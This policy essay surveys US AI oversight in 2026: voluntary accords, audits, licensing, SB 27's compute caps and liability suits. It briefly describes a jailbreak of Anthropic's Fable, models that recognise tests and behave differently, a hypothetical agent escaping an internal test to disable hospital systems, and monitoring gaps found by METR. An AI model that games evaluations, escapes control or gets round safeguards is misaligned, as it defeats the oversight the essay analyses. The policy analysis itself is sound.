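The federal government has relied on promises. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking other systems.
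2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Banks and other large companies organise their risk management in much the same way. The design is sensible because a flaw has to get past several groups with different jobs. But all four layers report inside the company, and the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

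The accord itself had no deadlines, but in December the companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for the controls, and they will aim to hold a board committee meeting. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The order is also odd, since the companies will hire auditors a month before the deadline for the standards those auditors will presumably apply.

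The accord also leaves open who counts as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that it does not specify what qualifications auditors need, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree on an audit scope so narrow that it excludes the largest risks. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules about who may perform them, but the criticism is correct.

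| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Enacted, audits from 2028 | Introduced December 2026 | Voluntary |
| Who chooses the auditor | The developer | The state | The developer |
| Timing | Once a year | Embedded in the company | No date for finishing |
| Who can act on the findings | Attorney General, by seeking fines | Emergency office, by emergency order | The company and its board |

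### What METR found at Anthropic

Some developers have let outsiders examine their safety claims, although no American law yet requires them to. Anthropic claimed in a risk report that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, assessed this claim in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026).

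METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because it thought the models weren't capable enough to do that kind of damage. It gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the methods behind it would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

A pass-or-fail audit would have left out most of this. It could have reported that the risk was low without explaining that this was mainly because the models couldn't yet do much harm. That reason is a warning about the next model, because each large improvement in capability weakens the argument that the risk is low. If safeguards had been the main reason, Anthropic could have kept them and had some confidence in a more capable successor.

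METR's assessment also depended on access to examples that the public version leaves out. These led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers can't examine the examples, so they have to take METR's word for this. Redacted reports in Illinois will create a similar problem for the public, although state officials will see the originals.

METR's conclusion is still a judgement about one kind of risk at one company on one date, and it was three months old when METR published it. METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods also make its own conclusion less certain, because much of the evidence came from Anthropic. An outside reviewer can find flaws in a company's argument much more easily than it can establish that a model is safe. Even so, a review that agrees with the company's conclusion but criticises most of its reasoning is good evidence that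 the reviewer was independent.

### Regulatory markets

Auditors check a company against rules somebody else wrote. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose letting private firms write the detailed rules as well as check compliance. Gillian Hadfield was then affiliated with OpenAI and the University of Toronto, and Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, so both had ties to companies the system would regulate.

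Hadfield and Clark argue that legislators and officials lack the technical knowledge to write good rules for AI and work much more slowly than the industry. Governments therefore tend to leave the details to technical standards bodies or the companies. But many of these details are choices about values, such as how much risk to accept in exchange for faster innovation, and voters never chose the people who make them. Hadfield and Clark want elected governments to make the value choices and private specialists to work out the methods.

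The government sets the outcomes it wants. These can be numerical limits, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions, or principles, such as a reasonably low incidence of accidents. Private regulators apply for licences by showing that their methods achieve the outcomes. AI companies must then buy regulatory services from a licensed regulator, but they can choose which one. The government supervises the regulators and can suspend or revoke the licence of one that fails.

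Suppose a government decides that no released model may give a novice substantial help in making a pathogen. Two firms, Alder and Birch, win licences. Alder runs its own tests on each model before release and uses software to continuously sample conversations for dangerous requests. Birch runs cheaper tests and reviews a sample of conversations every month.

A developer has to hire one of them and chooses Alder. The contract gives Alder access to the model and the power to impose penalties. Before the next release, Alder finds that users can get around the safeguards by splitting a dangerous question into harmless-looking parts. It orders the developer to fix this, which delays the release by three weeks. The developer is annoyed and considers switching to Birch.

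If Birch's cheaper tests would have caught the same problem, the move is good for everyone. Competition has made the same outcome cheaper to reach, and Alder has to improve its methods or lower its price. If Birch would have missed the problem, the government is supposed to notice. It might test the models of Birch's clients itself, find that they help novices and revoke Birch's licence. Birch would then lose all its clients, who would have to find another regulator. This threat should stop Birch from competing by being lenient.

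Hadfield and Clark expect such competition to produce better regulatory technology, including AI systems that monitor other AI systems, which they doubt the public sector would build. They also think private regulators could operate in many countries at once, with a licence from each, which would be easier than negotiating a detailed treaty. Governments could align their requirements or set different ones, though different requirements might cost more.

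### How competition could lower standards

All of this depends on the government noticing when Birch is lenient. That is feasible for fraud, because a bank's customers complain about it every day and the government can compare the rates at different banks. Catastrophes are too rare for the government to judge regulators this way. Suppose strict regulation keeps the yearly chance of a disaster at 0.1%, while lenient regulation lets it rise to 1%. A lenient regulator would have a 90% chance of avoiding one for ten years, against 99% for a strict regulator. After ten years without a disaster, the government would know very little about whether the regulator it had licensed was strict or lenient, and the lenient one would probably have more clients.

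The small number of frontier developers makes this worse. A regulator with three large clients can't easily afford to lose one, and each client knows it. The threat to revoke a regulator's licence is also less credible if only two or three regulators exist, because closing one would leave its clients with only one or two others to choose from.

A government could judge regulators on things that happen more often than disasters. It could count near misses, or secretly ask a developer to plant a flaw in a model and see whether the regulator finds it. Planted flaws seem particularly promising because the government would have a result within weeks. But it would need experts who can design realistic flaws, and Hadfield and Clark proposed regulatory markets partly because governments lack such experts.

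### Paying regulators to stay vigilant

How regulators are paid also matters. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) studied this with evolutionary game theory, which models how strategies spread when people copy the most successful ones. In their model, AI companies race to develop new capabilities and can go faster by neglecting safety. Private regulators decide whether to invest in better ways of detecting neglect, and the government decides how to reward the regulators.

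Bova and his colleagues found that paying regulators a bounty for each violation they catch can easily fail, because companies learn to adjust their behaviour to the regulator. Suppose careful testing costs a regulator $1 million a year and the bounty is $5 million. Companies behave well under a careful regulator, who therefore catches nobody and loses $1 million, while a careless regulator spends nothing and breaks even. Regulators gradually stop investing in tests, and companies go back to cutting corners.

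The researchers recommend "vigilant incentives", in which the government pays every regulator by default but withholds the payment from any that missed unsafe behaviour it should have detected. If the payment is $2 million in the same example, a careful regulator keeps $1 million after costs, even if it catches nobody, while a careless one keeps the full $2 million unless the government discovers what it missed. Being careful is therefore more profitable only if the government discovers more than half of such failures.

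This result is theoretical, and real regulators also care about their reputations and preventing disasters. But it identifies a mistake that a well-meaning government could easily make, since paying for results sounds like common sense. Vigilant incentives still require a competent government, because somebody has to check the regulators' work often enough to make neglect unprofitable.

### Credit ratings

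Several industries have relied on private inspectors for decades. Credit-rating agencies, which assess how likely a borrower is to repay, were in much the same position as Hadfield and Clark's regulators. The US government recognised certain agencies, and its rules pushed many banks and funds towards highly rated securities. The issuer of a security paid for the rating and could choose the agency.

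Before 2008, banks bundled risky mortgages into securities and took them to whichever rating agency offered the best rating. The government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission later found that Moody's had given its highest rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of those securities. The ratings were too high partly because the agencies assumed in their models that house prices would not fall across the whole country at once. But an agency that adopted more pessimistic assumptions would have lost business to its rivals.

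The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created an office to examine the credit rating agencies every year and told federal regulators to stop relying on ratings in their rules. The Senate had also voted to have a board assign agencies to many structured securities, which would have stopped issuers from shopping for favourable ratings. The final law replaced this with a study, and issuers still choose and pay the agencies that rate their securities.

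Good experimental evidence supports assigning auditors instead of letting companies choose them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment run with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. Those auditors often reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figures were well above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it doesn't show how much assignment would achieve alone. Smoke from a chimney is also much easier to measure than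 misalignment in a model. Still, the experiment is the best evidence available for letting the state choose the evaluators, as AB 1 does.

### Financial auditors

Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron and approved accounts that hid large debts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work, so Andersen could have lost more than its audit fee by challenging Enron's accounts. Enron collapsed in 2001, and Andersen followed in 2002 after prosecutors charged it with obstructing justice by destroying documents.

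Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act that year. It prohibited auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, gave independent directors the job of hiring auditors, and made the lead partners on each audit rotate every five years. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors' work and can fine or bar them, but companies still pay for their own audits.

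The oversight board seems to have helped. Some foreign governments refused to let it inspect auditors in their countries, which allowed Phillip Lamoreaux to compare similar auditors with and without the threat of inspection. In a 2016 study, he found that auditors the board could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its controls. But in 2023 the board's inspectors found that in about 46% of the audits they reviewed, the auditors had gathered too little evidence to support their opinions. The board deliberately selects many risky audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower.

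The ban on consulting is the easiest of these reforms to copy for AI. A firm that helps a developer write its safety framework or design its safeguards shouldn't audit them. An inspector of auditors would be harder to create, because AI evaluators lack the detailed standards that accountants have for what counts as sufficient evidence.

### Aircraft certification

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long delegated some of the work of certifying aircraft to employees of manufacturers such as Boeing, who act on the FAA's behalf. These employees know the aircraft far better than officials do, and flying became extremely safe while the arrangement was in use.

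Letting Boeing employees do certification work for the FAA failed badly with the 737 MAX. The aircraft had new software that could push its nose down automatically in response to a single faulty sensor. According to The Seattle Times, Boeing's safety analysis gave 0.6 degrees as the most the software could move the tail's stabiliser at a time. Boeing later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, and many FAA engineers didn't know. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. Investigators for the US House of Representatives found an internal Boeing survey from 2016 in which 39% of respondents who did this certification work said they had felt undue pressure.

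In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve each manufacturer's employee who acts on its behalf, and to review new safety-critical features before delegating their certification. It also introduced penalties for manufacturers that interfere with these employees. The FAA had already stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft, and returned part of that power only in 2025. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not replaced four bolts. The FAA then limited Boeing's monthly production of the aircraft and sent more of its own inspectors into the factories.

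## Licences, release approval and limits on development

An airline can't carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the FAA has certified the design. American law has no similar requirement for AI models. A company can publish the report that SB 53 requires and release the model on the same day, even if officials object.

Under a licensing law, the developer would have to wait for approval, which the state could refuse. The burden of proof would also move to the developer. California's Attorney General has to show that a company broke the law, whereas an applicant for a licence has to show that its product is safe enough. This matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, as it was when METR agreed that Anthropic's models probably posed a low risk but found the company's case for this inadequate. On that evidence, the side with the burden of proof would probably have lost, whether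 it was a government trying to prove danger or a developer trying to prove safety.

Some laws require companies to give notice and wait, but not to get approval. Companies planning a large merger in the United States must notify the government and usually wait 30 days. If officials do nothing, the merger goes ahead. To block it, they generally have to persuade a court.

### Training, internal use, release and operation

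A government could require permission before a company trains a model, uses it internally or releases it, and could claim the power to shut it down later. Members of Congress have proposed rules for most of these stages. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders has argued for banning the development of superintelligence. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers to submit advanced systems for federal testing before deployment, according to MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*. The AI Kill Switch Act would give the federal government clear authority to shut down models that have gone rogue, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, one of its sponsors.

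Officials know least about a model before it is trained. They can see how much computing power a company plans to use, but this has become a poor guide to what the model will be able to do. By the time of release they can test the finished model, but a release licence would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which began during an internal test. A power to withdraw models after release, which the EU already has, lets officials use evidence from real customers. However, withdrawal comes after some of the harm has been done, and it does little about open weights that people have already downloaded.

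Internal use is the most neglected stage, and probably the most important if AI systems will do much of the work of building their successors. A company could gain a lot from a dangerous model without selling it.

### The events of June and July 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order in response, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It told agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. The order also told agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before sharing them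 with other trusted partners. It expressly does not authorise any mandatory licence for developing or releasing AI models.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Mythos 5 or a related model, Fable 5. Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, and showing it to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, so the ban covered some of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, presumably because it couldn't reliably tell which customers were American.

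According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The technique essentially involved asking Fable to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. Anthropic found that it exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak.

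MeriTalk reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to strengthen its safeguards against hacking and cooperate more with the government. Access returned the next day.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 openly on 26 June, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners, whose names it shared with officials. OpenAI wrote that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default. The general release followed on 9 July, according to the schedule in Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026).

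The White House finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and that it does not clearly define either term.

### Whether this is licensing

Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, and sets out the argument more fully in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that no single step created a licence, but the government now influences what standards models must meet, who gets them early and when the public can have them. OpenAI's agreement was voluntary in name only, because it had seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier.

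US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic on 30 June that a licence was "no longer required" to export Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic had needed a licence to export the models for 18 days.

OpenAI's case is weaker evidence because nobody has shown that the government threatened the company, which also had commercial reasons to keep officials happy. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concludes that the order stops short of formal licensing, and warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part. A licensing law would avoid these gaps by making it illegal to sell an unlicensed model.

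The US government's power over releases is probably better described as a veto than a licence. It can stop a release it dislikes, so developers have good reason to ask first. But there is no process in which a developer can apply under a public standard and receive a decision with reasons by a fixed date. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls this the worst version of licensing, because the government acted after release, without agreed thresholds, and against a company it was already fighting over military contracts.

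Courts offer limited protection. Just Security argues that they would quickly stop a mandatory permit that had no basis in statute. However, export controls do have a statutory basis, and that statute exempts most decisions from the ordinary judicial review of government agencies. A company can still bring a constitutional claim, but a new model may be out of date before the case ends.

### California's proposed limit on research

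On 7 December 2026, State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. It targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. Becker said the bill would apply to the five laboratories moving fastest, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, give the most detailed account. They support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors. It would cover companies that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development in the past year and have trained a model with more than 10^25 operations. From 1 April 2027, two limits would apply to them:

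- A company could use no more than a set percentage of its computing power for frontier research and development, including training, experiments and running AI agents that do research.
- After finishing a model, a company would have to wait a set period before using it to automate that research. It could still test the model, train it further, use it for safety work and sell it to customers.

The bill leaves both the percentage and the waiting period blank. From July 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services could also require a minimum share of computing power for safety, or limit the rate of progress in other ways. It would first have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. Each violation could bring a daily fine of up to $1 million or a percentage of worldwide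 revenue (also left blank), whichever is greater.

Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power and uses 60 for research and development, 30 for customers and 10 for safety. A 40% cap on research and development would force it to move 20 units to other uses. But if its total computing power doubles every year, 40% of the total will be 60 units again after about seven months. A constant cap would therefore delay the company's research by about seven months, measured in computing power, and the delay would not grow. Only a cap that officials keep tightening would slow the company further. SB 27 would let the emergency office adjust the cap every quarter.

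A proportional cap also favours companies with many customers. A rival with 200 units, most of them serving customers, could use 80 for research while the first company used 40.

The company could also avoid most of the cut by reclassifying its work. It might rent 12 units to a friendly start-up, which runs experiments with the company's models and shares the results. It might label another 8 units safety work because they train the model to follow instructions more reliably, though this also makes the model more useful.

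| | Actual purpose | As reported |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 60 | 40 |
| Serving customers | 30 | 42 |
| Safety | 10 | 18 |

Lifland and colleagues worry about this kind of outsourcing. They also object that developers could choose the method of counting operations and the arrangement of chips that make the research share look smallest. The company would have to publish monthly reports of its computing use, but independent checks would begin only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap.

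The exemption for small models may be the largest gap. Neither limit covers a model trained on less than 10^25 operations, so a company could do its research with a new model slightly below that threshold. Lifland and colleagues think such a model might already outperform the older, larger ones that the waiting period would allow. They recommend removing or revising the exemption. Even so, they think the bill might gain about a year, under quite optimistic assumptions.

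The bill may also take effect late. California laws normally take effect the January after they pass, so meeting the April date would probably require a two-thirds vote in each house. Mowshowitz endorses the bill, but writes that a year ago he would have been too worried about poor or overly aggressive implementation to do so. He now thinks that risk is worth taking. That is reasonable if self-improving AI is less than a year away, as he believes it could be. If it is further off, legislators would do better to fix the definitions first.

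### Anthropic's leaked bill

In October 2026 Politico published a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the bill would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

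Such a law would have protected Anthropic in June. The Commerce Department would have needed to convince a judge that a narrow jailbreak threatened an imminent catastrophe, and on Anthropic's account of the evidence, the department would have failed. Anthropic said at the time that it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts.

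But "imminent" is a demanding standard. Suppose testers find, before release, that a model can help a novice make a pathogen. The developer's lawyers could point out that nobody has tried yet, and that a criminal would still need materials, a laboratory and several months. By the time a catastrophe was plainly imminent, the model might have millions of users. A better compromise, modelled on merger law, would let officials impose a short automatic delay but require them to persuade a court that the risk was substantial if they wanted a longer one.

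### How drug approval works

Drug regulation in the United States began with something close to that compromise. Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not objected within 60 days. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly found the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. Doctors then discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. It affected thousands of children abroad, but very few in the United States. In 1962 Congress required companies to get the FDA's approval before selling a drug, and to prove that it was effective as well as safe.

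A manufacturer usually tests a drug on a few dozen volunteers, then on up to several hundred patients, and finally on hundreds or thousands. In the later trials, some patients receive a placebo or an existing treatment so the FDA can compare the groups. The FDA aims to finish a standard review of a novel drug within ten months of accepting the application.

Delaying a good drug also kills people, but officials are less likely to hear about it than about the harm from a bad drug they approved, because patients who die waiting rarely know the good drug existed. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and use them to hire more reviewers, which made approvals faster. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster approvals had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Drugs approved in this period and later withdrawn for safety reasons caused the loss of at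 most about 56,000 years of life.

The calculation supports hiring enough reviewers, which would help with AI too, but it doesn't show that AI regulators should err on the side of speed. A bad drug harms the people who take it, and a company can withdraw it. The harm from a single mistake with a sufficiently dangerous model could outweigh all the benefits of faster approvals.

### How nuclear licensing works

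Nuclear power is closer to AI in this respect, because regulators want to prevent accidents that are too rare for them to estimate the frequency by counting past cases. To build and run a reactor, a company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and must show that the design can survive specified accidents, such as a broken cooling pipe. Engineers also estimate the chance of severe damage to the reactor's core by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. The commission's benchmark is less than one such accident in 10,000 years of operation.

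Producing this evidence is expensive. NuScale, which designs small reactors, says it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work preparing one application. The commission accepted the application in 2017, finished the technical review in 2020 and certified the design in 2023. Where such delays keep coal plants running, air pollution kills people, and a reactor's safety record does not count those deaths. In 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months.

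Even that would be a long time in AI, where leading companies release new models every few months. A licence that took 18 months would effectively ban the newest models, and a legislature that wants a ban should say so.

### Why AI has no agreed safety test

A drug trial tests a particular use in a sample of the patients who will take the drug, but people use a general-purpose model for almost anything, including uses that nobody imagined when it was tested. Some of them try to defeat its safeguards. Anthropic and outside testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before release and found no method that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks, but somebody found a narrow one soon afterwards.

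Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. If so, a regulator could approve a frontier model only by accepting some jailbreaks, and it would have to decide how many and how serious. That decision depends partly on what other models can already do, since a jailbreak adds little danger if a criminal can get the same help elsewhere.

Good test results are weaker evidence of safety for an AI model than for a reactor pump, because some models can recognise a test and behave differently. Engineers can also use the failure rates of pumps and valves to calculate the chance of a reactor disaster, but no comparable figures exist for AI.

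Semafor compares frontier models to the aeroplanes of the 1920s and suspects that the White House's secret framework contains no real test, because none exists yet. This is a good argument against a licence that claims to certify a model as safe, but a weaker one against narrow requirements. A regulator could measure fairly well whether a model finds new software flaws or helps novices with laboratory work, then ask the developer to explain in writing why its safeguards are sufficient. METR's review of Anthropic shows that outsiders can usefully criticise such an explanation, even if they can't score it.

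### Incumbents, officials and secrecy

Licences can protect the companies that already have them, because a large developer can afford a $500 million application and a start-up can't. According to the AI Now Institute, only participating companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, can see the details of the White House framework, which gives them another advantage. Supporters of SB 27 reply that it would restrict only the largest developers. That answers most of the objection, although a proportional cap could still hurt a new competitor that reached $1 billion in research spending before it had many customers.

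The danger of arbitrary power is a stronger objection. The James Madison Institute warns that any regulatory choke point will eventually become a political tool, and prefers voluntary testing by the Commerce Department. Conner gives the example of a government that secretly lets the Republican Party, but not the Democratic Party, use a new model before an election. The Federation of American Scientists points out that under the June order, the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it.

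These are strong arguments against the present arrangement, but not against a licensing law. The government blocked two models in June without such a law, and a statute could at least require published criteria, written reasons and a quick appeal. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) makes the opposite complaint to the institute's, that the order failed to make its framework mandatory.

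The Constitution may also limit an American licence. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it unclear whether model weights count as speech, but wants free-speech protections in any system that licenses them. In 1965 the Supreme Court required film censors to go to court promptly and prove that a film was unprotected speech. If judges treated weights the same way, the burden of proof would return to the government.

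Some secrecy is justified, because developers could train their models to pass a test if they knew its questions, and a detailed account of a model's hacking abilities might help criminals. But *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) argues that the government could still publish the kinds of risk that trigger a review, the standard of evidence and the procedure. The FDA keeps companies' trade secrets confidential while publishing its rules, and there is no obvious reason the NSA couldn't do the same.

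Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) argues that the government's restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. The delays in 2026 were short, lasting 13 days for the general release of GPT-5.6 and less than three weeks for Anthropic's models. The unpredictability may have done more harm, because Anthropic's customers lost access within hours and couldn't know when it would return. The exemption for open models also lets developers avoid the review by publishing a model's weights, which makes any later withdrawal nearly impossible.

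## Liability and insurance

A regulator who licenses AI models has to decide in advance which precautions are good enough, and nobody has a reliable test for that. Liability law lets the developer choose its precautions and makes it pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a model will probably cause $50 million of harm a year, and a monitoring system would prevent nearly all of it. A developer liable for the harm will buy the system if it costs $30 million a year but not if it costs $80 million. Both decisions are also right for society, and the developer can make them without any official knowing what the system costs or how well it works.

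Lawsuits can uncover more information than most regulators can. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand the other's internal documents and question its staff under oath, which may reveal what a company knew about a danger before releasing its model. A successful claimant can also win far more than SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation.

The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability should therefore be the main constraint on AI developers. He was replying to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful harm, mainly as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Who is right depends largely on what claimants have to prove and how much developers can pay.

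### What a claimant must prove

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a developer's internal test and disables a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The patient's family wants compensation.

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. The family would have to prove that the developer owed the patient a duty of care, that it did less than a reasonable company would have done, and that this failure caused the death. Judges sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably have prevented. If the developer skipped a $100,000 fix that would have removed a 10% chance of a $5 million loss, it was careless, because the expected loss was $500,000. But if it took every precaution known to the industry and the agent escaped anyway, the family would probably get nothing. This is a serious weakness of negligence law when applied to AI, where many failures have no known fix.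 Courts hearing negligence cases also rarely examine whether a company should have built the model at all.

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product. The defect can be in how the company designed or made the product, or in what it told customers about the risks. To prove a design defect, American claimants usually have to show that the product was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, or that a safer design was feasible and worth its cost. They don't have to prove carelessness, although arguing about safer designs often comes close to arguing that the company was careless. The family in the example would have another problem, because the developer hadn't sold the agent to anybody.

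Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. American courts apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger. Someone bitten by a neighbour's tiger doesn't have to show that the cage was badly built. Weil argues that frontier AI development belongs in the same category, because it is uncommon and can endanger others even when the developer is careful. The family of someone killed by an escaped AI agent would then only have to prove that the agent caused the death. For now, most American courts would probably require proof of negligence or a defect.

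Critics of strict liability worry that it would suppress useful products, since a developer would pay for all the harm it causes but couldn't charge for all the good. If a medical chatbot saves a hundred lives and causes one death, the company may owe millions for the death and earn only subscription fees from the people it saved. Similarly, by the mid-1980s lawsuits had led most American manufacturers of the whooping cough vaccine to stop selling it, although it prevented far more harm than it caused. Congress responded in 1986 with a compensation fund financed by a tax on vaccines. The critics' concern is a good reason to exempt a chatbot's ordinary mistakes from strict liability, but a weaker reason to exempt harm from escaped agents or from help with weapons, where the victims are strangers who got nothing from the product.

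### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The best-known American case concerns Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters, most of them created by other users. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 after long and intimate conversations with these characters. That October she sued the company, its two founders and Google, claiming, among other things, that the app was defectively designed and lacked adequate warnings.

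*Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), a set of slides from George Mason University, quotes the main arguments for the defence. The company argued that the First Amendment protects the chatbot's output as speech, that product liability doesn't apply to a service or to ideas, and that Garcia had not identified any legal duty the company had broken.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's case proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. On this reasoning, Garcia could sue over missing age checks, but probably not over an idea that a character expressed. Only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress failed, as Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports.

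The claims against Google survived because it allegedly played a substantial part in integrating its models into the app. Google denies this. K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) points out that product liability could therefore reach the supplier of the underlying technology as well as the company whose name is on the app. This matters for frontier developers because thousands of other businesses build on their models.

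Judge Conway had decided only that the claims could go forward, and in January 2026 the parties agreed to settle. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes whether the chatbot was a product as an open question, because the court never reached the merits. The settlement spared Garcia years of litigation, but it left no binding precedent and kept the evidence out of a public trial. A developer with enough money can keep settling its weakest cases for a long time.

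### Raine v. OpenAI and the cases that followed

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT fostered emotional dependency, gave him information about how to kill himself and had inadequate safeguards. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that they claim strict product liability as well as negligence, arguing that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than a hundred times, and that he had broken its terms of use.

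In February 2026 a California judge coordinated the Raines' case with others in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), so that one court could manage them together. The proceeding covered twelve cases at that point, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), and 33 by 1 December, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Early in the year the court had not resolved duty, defect or causation in the Raines' case. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) still treats it as an open question whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

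Causation is probably the hardest thing for the families to prove. A suicide usually has several causes, and OpenAI can argue that a person who was already ill might have died anyway. But the families have unusually good evidence, because the chat logs record what ChatGPT wrote and when, while a cancer patient suing a chemical factory has no comparable record.

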